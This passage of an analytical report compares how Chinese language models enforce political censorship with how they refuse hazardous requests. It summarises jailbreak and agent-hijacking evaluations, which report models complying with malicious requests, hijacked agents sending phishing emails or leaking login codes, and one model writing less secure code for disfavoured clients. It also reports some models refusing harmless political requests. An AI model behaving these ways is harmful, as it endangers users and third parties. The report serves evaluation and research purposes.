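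These figures are less stark than Amodei's remark, although they may concern a later version of the model. They also show that Anthropic's own models answered about half of the questions. In a later written question to Clark, Representative Haley Stevens assumed that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, replied with the counts of 4, 13 and 12, which don't support that assumption.

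Refusals matter more when a model can provide dangerous information. In evaluations on designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, R1-0528 scored about 22 out of 100, compared with more than 80 for Claude Sonnet 4. But R1 beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions of one weaponisation test. Overall, Anthropic concluded that the R1 models created no materially new national security risk. Their weak refusals were more a warning about what DeepSeek might release later than an immediate danger.

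Clark also told the committee that the main sign of intervention Anthropic saw in DeepSeek's models was their conformity to Communist Party doctrine. His testimony was an early version of the contrast between political control and protection against misuse. His evidence of political control came from a separate kind of test, in which R1 acted as a content moderator and rated online posts. Ratings of posts and refusals of weapons questions have no common scale, so the two results can't show how much stronger one kind of control was than the other.

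### Tests in Chinese

In February 2025 a team at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms operator, published what it believed was the first safety evaluation of R1 in Chinese. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark based on TC260-003, the Chinese standard with the 31 risks. The first part of the benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to test whether models can recognise risky content in all five groups of risks. The second part contains risky questions that a model should decline. Like the standard's own must-refuse bank, it covers only the socialist core values and discrimination.

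| Group of risks | R1, recognised | V3, recognised | R1, refused | V3, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 64.9% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 86.5% |
| Discrimination | 50.2% | 67.0% | 32.0% | 23.9% |
| Commercial violations | 89.4% | 96.9% | – | – |
| Rights of other people | 86.8% | 87.3% | – | – |
| Sensitive services | 95.0% | 88.9% | – | – |
| Overall | 71.4% | 84.2% | 67.6% | 59.8% |

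China Unicom tested only Chinese models. Among them, R1 refused the most core-values questions and, after V3, the fewest discrimination questions. The core-values group also covers terrorism and violence, so R1's 94 percent refusal rate doesn't measure political refusals alone. The rate is consistent with DeepSeek having trained R1 hardest on the risks that Chinese regulators list first. But R1 did badly on discrimination, which the regulators also list and give a larger minimum share of the must-refuse bank. Listing a risk evidently didn't guarantee that DeepSeek had trained R1 for it.

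R1's low score for recognising violations of core values seems to contradict its high refusal rate, but the graders may have marked evasive replies as wrong. In one of the paper's examples, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about sovereignty over a disputed reef in the South China Sea with a "safe response" and did not choose an option.

Cisco found no refusals in 50 requests, while China Unicom found no harmful responses from R1. The published percentages imply about 460 questions in the refusal part of China Unicom's test. The two results don't conflict, because only Cisco's test attacked the model and the tests covered different harms. China Unicom's result also depends on a lenient grader. In another of the paper's examples, R1 suggested ways to bring about age discrimination, yet its harm rate for discrimination was 0.00 percent.

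R1's safety also depended on the language of the questions. For *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,100 test questions based on the same Chinese standard and put them to R1 and V3 in Chinese and English. The researchers came mainly from Beihang University in Beijing and the AI security lab of the Chinese company 360. R1 gave unsafe responses to 14.8 to 28.0 percent of the questions in Chinese and 54.3 to 69.0 percent in English, depending on the group of risks. V3's rates differed far less between the languages. Since the questions were the same, most of R1's gap probably comes from training that didn't carry over well into English, the language of the American tests.

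These researchers' definition of unsafe doesn't always match an American tester's. In English, R1 gave unsafe responses to 59.5 percent of the core-values questions, and some of those responses may have been frank answers about Chinese politics. Language made much less difference with jailbreaks, when R1's rate of unsafe responses was typically 80 to 90 percent in Chinese and 85 to 95 percent in English.

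### What was known by mid-2025

By the middle of 2025, it was reasonably clear that attacks could easily overcome R1's refusals of hazardous requests. Teams with very different interests had found this, including one with a member from a Chinese security company, so American commercial bias is an unlikely explanation. On plain requests in English, R1 also gave harmful help more often than the leading closed American models, although it still declined many requests. Its exact rates were much less certain because two samples had only 50 and 24 questions, and Enkrypt AI reported no sample size.

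Nearly all of this evidence concerned one developer, so it was far less clear whether any of it applied to Chinese models in general. Ying and colleagues also ran their jailbreaks on five models from other Chinese companies. The attacks succeeded only 1.9 percent of the time on average against Tencent's Hunyuan, but more than 85 percent of the time in nine categories against QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. Some of the more resistant models were available only through their developers' services, where filters outside the model may have helped.

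Comparisons with open-weight models from outside China were scarce too. Cisco tested one, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* tested two small ones. When Cisco later attacked eight open-weight models in multi-turn conversations, the highest success rate was 92.78 percent, against a model from the French company Mistral, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The US government's larger evaluation of DeepSeek did not appear until September 2025.

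Separate studies were documenting R1's political answers, but no one had yet used matched requests to compare them with its hazard refusals. The claim that R1 kept to the party line more consistently than it refused requests for help with weapons was therefore plausible but unproven.

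## How DeepSeek and Qwen hold to political positions

Political control can affect a Chinese chatbot's answer in two places. The company's servers may block the question or the reply, or the model itself may repeat the official position or refuse to answer. Only the second kind comes with downloaded weights.

### Filters in the chat services

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, examined five services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. The researchers presented the study in February 2026 at NDSS, a network security conference, but they collected the data in March 2025, and the companies update these services often. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 sensitive questions and asked each one five times per service in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional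 Chinese. They also recorded the traffic between the service and the browser to see where each block happened and what the server had sent before it.

The services blocked responses at up to three stages. Input filters rejected questions, some services stopped after searching the web, and output filters could remove an answer from the screen partway through. Qwen, for example, wrote an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping as China's leader, and the service replaced it with a content security warning.

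The table gives the number of questions, out of 80 in each language, that a service blocked at least once in five attempts.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Total of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 (78%) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 (49%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 (37%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 (26%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 (6%) |

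Input filters usually blocked the same question all five times. Output filters blocked answers to 349 questions at least once, but only 29 of those questions were blocked every time. An input filter checks the same text on each attempt, while an output filter checks a newly written answer that may or may not mention a forbidden name.

A refusal rate from a live service depends on how many times the tester asks each question. DeepSeek's service blocked 37 percent of the questions at least once, but it blocked only 230 of 1,200 attempts, or 19 percent. Someone who asked each question once would have reported about half the 37 percent rate.

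The table counts only blocks by the service, so Doubao's low count doesn't show that it discusses Chinese politics freely. If a model gives the official line, an output filter has little to block. Ablove and colleagues saw Qwen do this in one of five attempts when they asked it in Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had lost his post. It described a normal rotation of officials that time, but mentioned reports of an affair in the other four. The researchers concluded that training alone is too unreliable to satisfy Chinese regulators, which would explain why the companies also run filters. The filters worked the same way when the researchers connected from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, so they also affect users outside mainland China.

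### Scripted answers in the downloaded weights

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied political censorship in DeepSeek-R1. They needed prompts that were politically sensitive but otherwise harmless. Promptfoo, a maker of AI testing tools, had published 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese topics in early 2025. But OpenAI's o3-mini refused about 83 percent of them too, because many asked for something harmful and merely set it in China. Counting all of R1's refusals of these prompts as political would therefore have included refusals of hazardous requests.

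The researchers therefore built their own set of prompts. They took topics from an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, then gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They dropped any question that at least one of three non-Chinese models flagged as unsafe. Of the rest, they kept the ones that R1 censored, about 10,030 prompts in English.

R1 censored these prompts in two ways. For 97.3 percent of them, it gave a template-like answer favourable to China, such as a statement that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. For the other 2.7 percent, it replied that it could not answer. R1 usually writes out its reasoning before it replies, but in both cases it left the reasoning empty.

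The collection can't show how often R1 censors sensitive questions in general, because the researchers chose prompts that it censored. Their second test is more informative because it used 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 topics and more than 90 percent of them on 86. The lowest rate was 67 percent, on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign.

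Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, saw the same missing reasoning in a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. In a sample of 300 responses, the reasoning ended as soon as it began in 96 percent of refusals. But only 60 percent of the responses without reasoning were refusals. The others included short replies to harmless questions and longer answers that followed the party line. Skipping the reasoning also did little to cause refusals, since the model refused only three of 100 harmless questions when the researchers made it skip the reasoning. The missing reasoning is better understood as a sign that the model is repeating a memorised response.

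When this model was asked which topics it refuses, its answers covered crime, weapons and self-harm but missed nearly all the sensitive Chinese topics. Rager and colleagues found those only with an automated search.

Training a model to give scripted answers seems to take little training data. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples for a small Qwen model. The model then censored 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, and its scores on mathematics and science tests changed little. The censorship also spread to other sensitive topics. A real developer must cover many more topics and avoid refusing ordinary questions, which would take more work. Even so, the result makes it less likely that political training alone uses a large part of a developer's computing power.

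### Recognising a topic and deciding how to answer

Frank's account of post-training separates detecting a topic from choosing a response. Frank tested this idea on nine small open-weight models, eight from Chinese developers and one from Microsoft. For each model, Frank trained a simple classifier to distinguish sensitive Chinese topics from similar harmless ones using the model's internal states. The classifiers scored 100 percent on their training prompts, but they did the same when the labels were random, so that score is not evidence that the models detect sensitive topics.

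In a stricter test, the classifier was trained on five topics and tested on a sixth. Its accuracy was between 92 and 100 percent for the eight models with published results, and 98 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Politically sensitive topics are about as easy to detect in Phi-4-mini's internal states as in the Chinese models', so recognising such topics doesn't depend on training in Chinese censorship.

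The models differed much more in how they answered. Human reviewers coded 32 responses in Chinese from each of four models, and could give a response more than one label.

| Model | Developer | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | Z.ai | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
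| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

GLM-4 was the only one of the four models that refused anything, and it was also by far the most accurate. Ranking them by refusals would make GLM-4 look the most censored and Qwen2.5 look completely open, even though reviewers labelled 94 percent of Qwen2.5's answers as propaganda.

Frank found signs that Alibaba's models have moved in this direction. On 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese, Qwen2.5 refused one, Qwen3 refused four, and two sizes of Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, refused none. The average slant of the answers rose from 4.33 to 4.83 to 5.00, the maximum on Frank's propaganda scale. A benchmark that counted only refusals would rate the latest models as the least censored.

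The evidence for this trend is thin. The drop in refusals from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 is only four answers, and the models differ in size. Two responses from the larger Qwen3.5 model were short censorship scripts that another grader might have called refusals. One AI judge gave all the slant scores, and AI judges tend to report more political evasion than people do. But the same judge gave the models scores of about 1 on matching questions about Western events, such as the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in 1970, so it wasn't giving everything a high score. Developers also have a reason to make this change, since the Chinese standard limits how often a model may refuse ordinary questions about China.

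Frank argues that the models still have the facts they leave out. To test this, Frank interfered with the internal signal for political sensitivity in four models. Three of them stopped refusing, but their accurate answers in the human-coded sample rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, which is limited support for such a strong claim. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, began to confuse historical events and described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. In that model, factual knowledge and political control may be harder to separate.

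Political and hazard refusals appear to be more independent of each other. In four of the five models Frank compared, the internal signals for the two were almost unrelated. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) report in *Refusal Steering* that they removed political refusals from an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, which continued to refuse harmful requests.

### Guided answers

The Chinese Communist Party calls its policy of shaping public opinion "guidance". *Guided Intelligence*, a report by the Swedish government's Psychological Defence Agency on models from ten companies, contrasts guidance with censorship that only reacts to forbidden content. A guided answer addresses the question but leads the reader towards the official view.

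The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, tested Alibaba's Qwen3 for political guidance by asking it about China's international communication in Chinese, English and Danish. The English answers showed the most guidance. According to the website Lingua Sinica, they used ready-made statements like those of China's foreign ministry, and one blamed negative opinion abroad on "misinformation, misunderstanding or deliberate smearing". The China Media Project suggested that regulators and Alibaba might see English speakers as a priority audience.

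That explanation is speculative, and the China Media Project itself called the test preliminary. A larger experiment found that language had the opposite effect. CEIAS, a Central European think tank, asked Chinese models about politics and human rights in other countries. On the most sensitive topics, 24 percent of answers in English made significant use of Chinese government framing, compared with 59 percent in Mandarin.

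CEIAS also found guidance in answers about other countries, which most tests don't cover. When asked about the opposition or ethnic minorities in another country, a model sometimes recited China's official positions and stopped discussing that country altogether. A test limited to questions about Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xinjiang would miss this behavior. Kimi switched to party messaging in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four.

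CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported on research, released that autumn, that described Qwen as programmed for censorship. Among other omissions, the model did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. People have downloaded Qwen more than 3 billion times, according to CBS News, and Airbnb and Uber use it. Many users who aren't subject to Chinese internet rules therefore still get answers shaped by them.

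The German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark on 967 sensitive topics in September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's Czech news article *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41 percent of cases. In the rest they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

In October, the company Interpretic AI tested Qwen3.8-27B with 113 sensitive questions in Chinese. An AI judge rated 98 of the answers, or 87 percent, as censored. *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net, notes that the company didn't say which model judged the answers or whether people checked the ratings. Interpretic released an "uncensored" version of Qwen at the end of the month, so it had an interest in finding a high rate.

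### How robust the refusals are

R1 usually keeps refusing political questions when the user rephrases them. Naseh and colleagues asked it 30 questions on each topic, varying the wording and approach, and on most topics R1 censored all 30. Frank found that Chinese models tended to refuse certain topics even when the question was mild, while Phi-4 refused only provocative versions.

Changes of language have more effect. Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 English prompts and tried them on R1 again.

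| Language | Share of prompts that R1 censored |
|---|---|
| English | 100% (by selection) |
| Chinese | 99.6% |
| Korean | 81.3% |
| Farsi | 61.2% |

The researchers chose the prompts because R1 had censored them in English, so any other language would probably score lower, and the table can't show that R1 is strictest in English. But the drop to 61 percent in Farsi is too large to explain by ordinary variation. It suggests that DeepSeek's political training only partly carried over to languages DeepSeek had given less attention.

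Other models show the opposite language effect. In Frank's test, GLM-Z1, another small Z.ai model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive prompts in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese. However, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested the DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen chatbots, found nearly the same results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. The services' filters may explain some of that consistency.

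Political refusals were easy to break with deliberate attacks. Naseh and colleagues used a simple jailbreak to make R1 fully answer 97.9 percent of the prompts it had censored. Ablove and colleagues got past the filters in all five services for every blocked question they tried. The early 2025 attacks on R1's hazard refusals had success rates of about 40 to 100 percent. The attacks differed too much for a precise ranking, but these results don't suggest that R1's political refusals are much harder to break than its hazard refusals.

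The contrast is stronger when nobody attacks the model. R1 avoided nearly every plain question on most of the 96 political topics, but gave harmful responses to 30 percent of plain HarmBench requests. This comparison also uses unmatched lists, and the political topics came from material that Chinese censors had already removed. The results fit a narrower version of the common claim, that R1 follows its political training more consistently than its safety training in ordinary use. Its political refusals are not robust, though, if that means they can withstand a determined user.

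Political behaviour can also disappear or return when someone makes a new version of a model. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on R1's outputs, and Naseh and colleagues found censorship in at most 0.3 percent of these models' responses to the English prompts. That is hard to reconcile with Rager and colleagues' finding that the 70-billion-parameter model refused a wide range of Chinese political topics. Different prompts might explain part of the gap, since Rager and colleagues had the model write its own requests for help on each topic. Language also matters, because the DeepSeek model in Frank's table is one of the six smaller models, and reviewers labelled 78 percent of its answers in Chinese as propaganda.

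Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 to remove the censorship. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in the retrained model. Rager and colleagues also found none in a 70-billion-parameter version running at full precision, but the model refused again on 10 groups of topics when it was compressed to use less memory. Perplexity had been serving the compressed version to customers and fixed the problem in April 2025. The Swedish report also found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance.

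Results also vary a great deal among Chinese developers. Frank screened 46 models on 32 questions about China and 32 matching ones about Western events, and got usable data from 38. Baidu's Ernie and Qwen3-8B each censored the China questions 74 percentage points more often than the Western ones. The gap was only 9 points for Moonshot's Kimi K2, and a DeepSeek V3 model from March 2025 showed almost none. An earlier run with only eight questions had put Kimi K2 at 88 points and the DeepSeek model at 75, which shows that a very short list can be misleading. Amazon's Nova, an American model, had a gap of 38 points, larger than most of the Chinese models had.

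### Political terms in coding requests

Mentioning a political topic in a request may also affect the quality of nonpolitical work. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet.

Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models, ran a similar test on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and published it in October 2026. According to anoni.net, Hirundo repeatedly asked the model for the same web application, in which users could register, log in and save private text, and changed only the sentence that named the client. Hirundo then used an existing benchmark to run and attack each application.

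| Client or condition | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US defence contractor | Chinese defence contractor | 70% against 59% open to at least one attack |
| US defence contractor, with added security instructions | neutral client, same instructions | 74% against 59% open to at least one attack |
| Hong Kong democracy group | neutral client | nearly half against about a third exposing private data |

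Hirundo's statistical tests indicated that none of the three gaps was likely due to chance. But Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, so the effect on ordinary coding work is probably smaller. It also chose the American and Hong Kong clients as extreme cases. By early November nobody seemed to have repeated the test independently, and Hirundo was offering a modified version of the model that it said fixed the problem.

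The test also cannot show that Alibaba intended any of this. Models learn associations between topics and kinds of text, and one trained to treat a subject as unwelcome might do worse work whenever that subject appears. The practical risk to the client is the same either way. Weak code may go into use without anyone noticing, whereas a developer who gets a refusal at least knows to use another model.

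### American models and Chinese training data

Beijing-friendly answers may have causes other than developers' political training. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a study in *Nature*. The researchers asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and English, then checked which answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions.

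| Model | Chinese answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |

If language made no difference, these figures would be close to 50 percent. They compare two answers from the same model, so they don't measure how favourable either answer was. A Chinese answer could be milder than the English one and still describe the Tiananmen crackdown accurately.

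The researchers suspected that the models' training data included Chinese state media, and they tested its effect on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta trained on very little of it. After further training on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news, the model gave more Beijing-friendly answers than the original version did nearly 80 percent of the time. With 64,000 examples, it described China as a democracy. The researchers couldn't retrain Claude or GPT in this way, but those models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media at rates of 3 to almost 10 percent, so their training data probably included some of it.

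Across 37 countries, not only China, the American models tended to describe governments with less press freedom more favourably when asked in the country's main language. This is consistent with models absorbing whatever a government allows people to publish. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty and also found that the same model could take different positions in Chinese and English. Ko sits in Taiwan's parliament and so has a stake in the question.

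American models sometimes refuse political requests about China as well. Osmonbekov also reports on a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions. The Board asked ten models from DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI for material criticising leaders in ten countries. On average, the models refused 34 percent of the requests about countries that restrict political speech, including China, and 14 percent of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick each refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing. In one refusal, Llama wrote that criticism of government leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China.

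Training data is therefore a plausible cause of some of the slant in Chinese models, which were presumably trained on much of the same state media, but it can't easily explain the rest. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so the two share most of their early training data, yet V3 censored only 13.4 percent of the prompts that Naseh and colleagues had collected from R1. Their selection of prompts exaggerates the gap, but a difference that large suggests that R1's later training contributed. State media in the training data also wouldn't make a model skip its reasoning before a stock reply, or make a server delete an answer the model has already written.

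## The US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a 69-page evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It tested them for political slant and for help with malicious requests, which earlier testers had mostly studied separately. According to Axios, it was the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with the leading US models by a government agency.

### The tests before the report

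The US government's CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article from the summer of 2026 by a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department and saw the testing. The government then did not publish the results for months, which the writer blames on indecision among the Commerce Department's leaders.

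The article gives no figures from that first test. It is one person's account, and the writer wants faster testing and restrictions on Chinese models. If the account is right, the government had its own results about when Cisco and Enkrypt AI published theirs. Businesses deciding whether to use R1 had to rely on companies that sold security products.

The State and Commerce Departments were also jointly testing Chinese models for political slant, according to a July 2025 Reuters report carried in The Standard as *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*. Officials gave the models standard lists of questions in Chinese and English and scored how closely the answers followed the Communist Party's line. CAISI's political test works in much the same way, though it may not have used the same questions.

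### Models and test conditions

The three DeepSeek models were R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, which was the most capable. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of these four, only gpt-oss has open weights.

CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The table shows the percentage of tasks that six of the models solved on four of the benchmarks. CAISI listed these percentages in a later evaluation.

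| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |

DeepSeek's models nearly matched the American ones on general knowledge but were well behind on cybersecurity tasks. That gap limits how much harm people can do by exploiting the models' weak refusals.

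Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the models from their weights rather than through their developers' services. That can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, since OpenAI and Anthropic haven't released the weights of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4. The DeepSeek results therefore reflect only the safeguards trained into the models. The results for those three US models may also reflect filters on the companies' servers.

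### Agent hijacking

CAISI used AgentDojo, a public framework for testing AI agents, for the hijacking test, according to *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (Tom's Hardware, 2025). In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and sent out users' login credentials. Checking whether an agent took these actions is easier than judging whether a text is harmful.

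CAISI reported that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, was on average 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. Its summary doesn't give the two rates behind that ratio, so they could be, for example, 1 and 12 percent or 5 and 60 percent. News reports give some rates for the other two DeepSeek models, R1 in Ticong and V3.1 in Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

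| What the attacker wanted | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek rate | US rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login codes | R1 | 37% | 4% |
| Phishing emails sent | V3.1 | 48% | 0% (leading US model) |

Attackers succeeded between a third and half of the time on these two tasks, which is a concern for anyone who plans to give such an agent access to an email account. R1-0528 may have done better, since CAISI considered it more secure than either model in the table.

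The 12-fold figure compares DeepSeek's open-weight models with only two "frontier models", GPT-5 and Opus 4, both of which are closed. For gpt-oss, CAISI found only that it was at least as resistant to hijacking as the DeepSeek models.

### Jailbreaking

Unlike the hijacking test, the jailbreaking test measures refusals of hazardous requests. CAISI used a well-known jailbreaking technique to give the models overtly malicious requests about harmful biology, hacking and other cybercrime. R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the US reference models.

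Ticong gives somewhat different figures, reporting that the DeepSeek models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted uses in 95 to 100 percent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 percent for the US models. R1-0528's 94 percent is just below the DeepSeek range, so the ranges probably cover particular topics rather than the whole test.

According to Just Security, CAISI asked one of DeepSeek's models to assist with cybercrime, such as hijacking webcams and running romance-investment frauds, and it helped every time. That compliance rate matches the top of Ticong's range and may come from the same test. But the article doesn't mention a jailbreak, so readers could easily think the model complied without one.

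CAISI's summary doesn't include how often the models complied with the same requests without a jailbreak, so readers can't tell how much of the 94 percent compliance was due to the jailbreak. The same is true of Cisco's 100 percent figure. FlagEval's and Anthropic's tests of R1-0528 included requests without a jailbreak, but the requests were different from CAISI's, so the results can't provide the missing comparison.

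FlagEval's set of known jailbreaks worked on R1-0528 less than half as often as CAISI's technique did. The two tests also used different requests and graders, so the 94 percent figure applies to CAISI's test setup, not to jailbreaks in general.

The American models' 8 percent rate is limited as evidence of their safety because CAISI used a well-known jailbreak. In an earlier post about hijacking tests, NIST warned that evaluations need to adapt because new systems address known attacks. CAISI's result shows that the US companies had largely dealt with a common attack and DeepSeek hadn't, but not that GPT-5 or Opus 4 would hold out against a skilled attacker. Still, most people who want to misuse a chatbot will probably try a jailbreak they can find online, and for them the difference between 8 and 94 percent is very large.

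DeepSeek's weaker hacking skills only partly offset its greater compliance with jailbroken requests. If an attacker used the jailbreak to ask for help with tasks as hard as those in Cybench, and a model's willingness to help didn't depend on whether it could solve the task, R1-0528 would agree and succeed about 33 percent of the time (0.94 × 0.355). A model with GPT-5's skill and the American models' average compliance rate would do so about 6 percent of the time (0.08 × 0.735). This estimate is crude because the malicious requests differ from the Cybench tasks, but it suggests that the weaker model could be more useful to a criminal.

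### Political narratives

CAISI built its own test of Chinese censorship because no standard one existed. According to Daily Security Review, the test had 190 free-response questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, which CAISI asked in English and Chinese. CAISI reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US reference models.

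Ticong reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points 5 percent of the time in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the US models. V3.1's rate was therefore about twice the American rate in English and four to six times as high in Chinese, so the headline ratio fits its Chinese answers much better.

Ticong describes these figures as shares of responses, but CAISI's alignment score counts talking points. If a question has four talking points and the answer repeats one, that answer scores 25 percent. The model's overall score is the average over all the questions. A score of 12 percent could mean that about one answer in eight repeats every talking point and the rest repeat none, or that about half the answers each repeat one talking point in four. A reader would probably notice the propaganda much sooner in the first case.

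The English result is also rather uncertain with 190 questions. The gap between 5 percent and about 2.5 percent is equivalent to roughly five fully aligned answers, which could be chance. The gap in Chinese is equivalent to about 18 such answers, which is much harder to explain by chance.

The score may also miss some political refusals. Unless CAISI graded refusals separately, a model that only says it can't discuss Tiananmen would score zero, because its answer contains no talking points. A model that refused every political question could therefore look completely uncensored. Frank warned about the opposite problem, audits that count refusals but miss propaganda.

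This may partly explain why CAISI's percentages are so much lower than those of Naseh and colleagues. Naseh and colleagues chose topics that Chinese censors had already removed, and they classified each whole answer as censored or not. CAISI asked a broader set of questions and counted agreement with individual claims.

In December 2025, CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but on a larger set of questions, the model agreed with only about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese. CAISI warned that scores on this set aren't directly comparable with those in the September report.

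In its December results, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was as censored in Chinese as the older R1-0528, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. These results don't fit Just Security's claim that CAISI has found political alignment "deepening with every new Chinese model" in Mandarin, English and other languages.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so a filter on the company's servers can't have caused the slant. MEXC's *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk* quotes the report's statement that Chinese government filtering was "built directly into DeepSeek models". The test can't show how much of the slant DeepSeek deliberately trained into the models.

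### Why the two results have no common scale

CAISI measured different things in its political and jailbreaking tests, so the results shouldn't be read together as evidence that DeepSeek's models are firm on politics and weak on hazards.

| | Political test | Jailbreaking test |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester asks | an ordinary question | an overtly malicious request, with a known jailbreak |
| What the score counts | share of party talking points the answer agrees with | share of requests the model responds to |
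| What a high score means | the model follows the official line | the model's refusals have failed |
| DeepSeek | 5% in English, 12% in Chinese (V3.1) | 94% (R1-0528) |
| US reference models | 2–3% | 8% |

CAISI's political score measures how often the slant appears. It doesn't show whether the slant is "firm", meaning that it holds up under pressure, because the test includes no attempts to make the model abandon its position. A model could repeat the party line when asked an ordinary question and drop it as soon as the user rewords the question. R1 did something close to this when Naseh and colleagues used a simple jailbreak on it.

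V3.1 agreed with 12 percent of the talking points in Chinese and 5 percent in English. These rates are notable only because the American models' rates were much lower. On their own, V3.1's rates would count against the idea of firm political control.

Comparing ratios also fails to show whether DeepSeek differs more from US models on hazards or on politics, because the largest possible ratio depends on the US score. R1-0528 responded to about 12 times as many malicious requests as the US models did, while the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many party narratives. Since no model can score above 100 percent, a US score of 8 percent limits the ratio to 12.5, while a score of 2 or 3 percent allows a ratio of 33 to 50. R1-0528 is therefore close to the maximum on the jailbreaking test, while the political ratio is far below its maximum. The jailbreaking ratio also changes if one counts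 refusals instead of responses. The US models refused 92 percent of malicious requests and R1-0528 refused 6 percent, so the US models were about 15 times as likely to refuse.

CAISI could have made its results on political and hazardous requests comparable by asking each model for accurate accounts of events like the Tiananmen crackdown and for help with malicious acts, first without a jailbreak and then with the same jailbreak for both. It could then have compared the share of requests that the model fulfilled on each subject.

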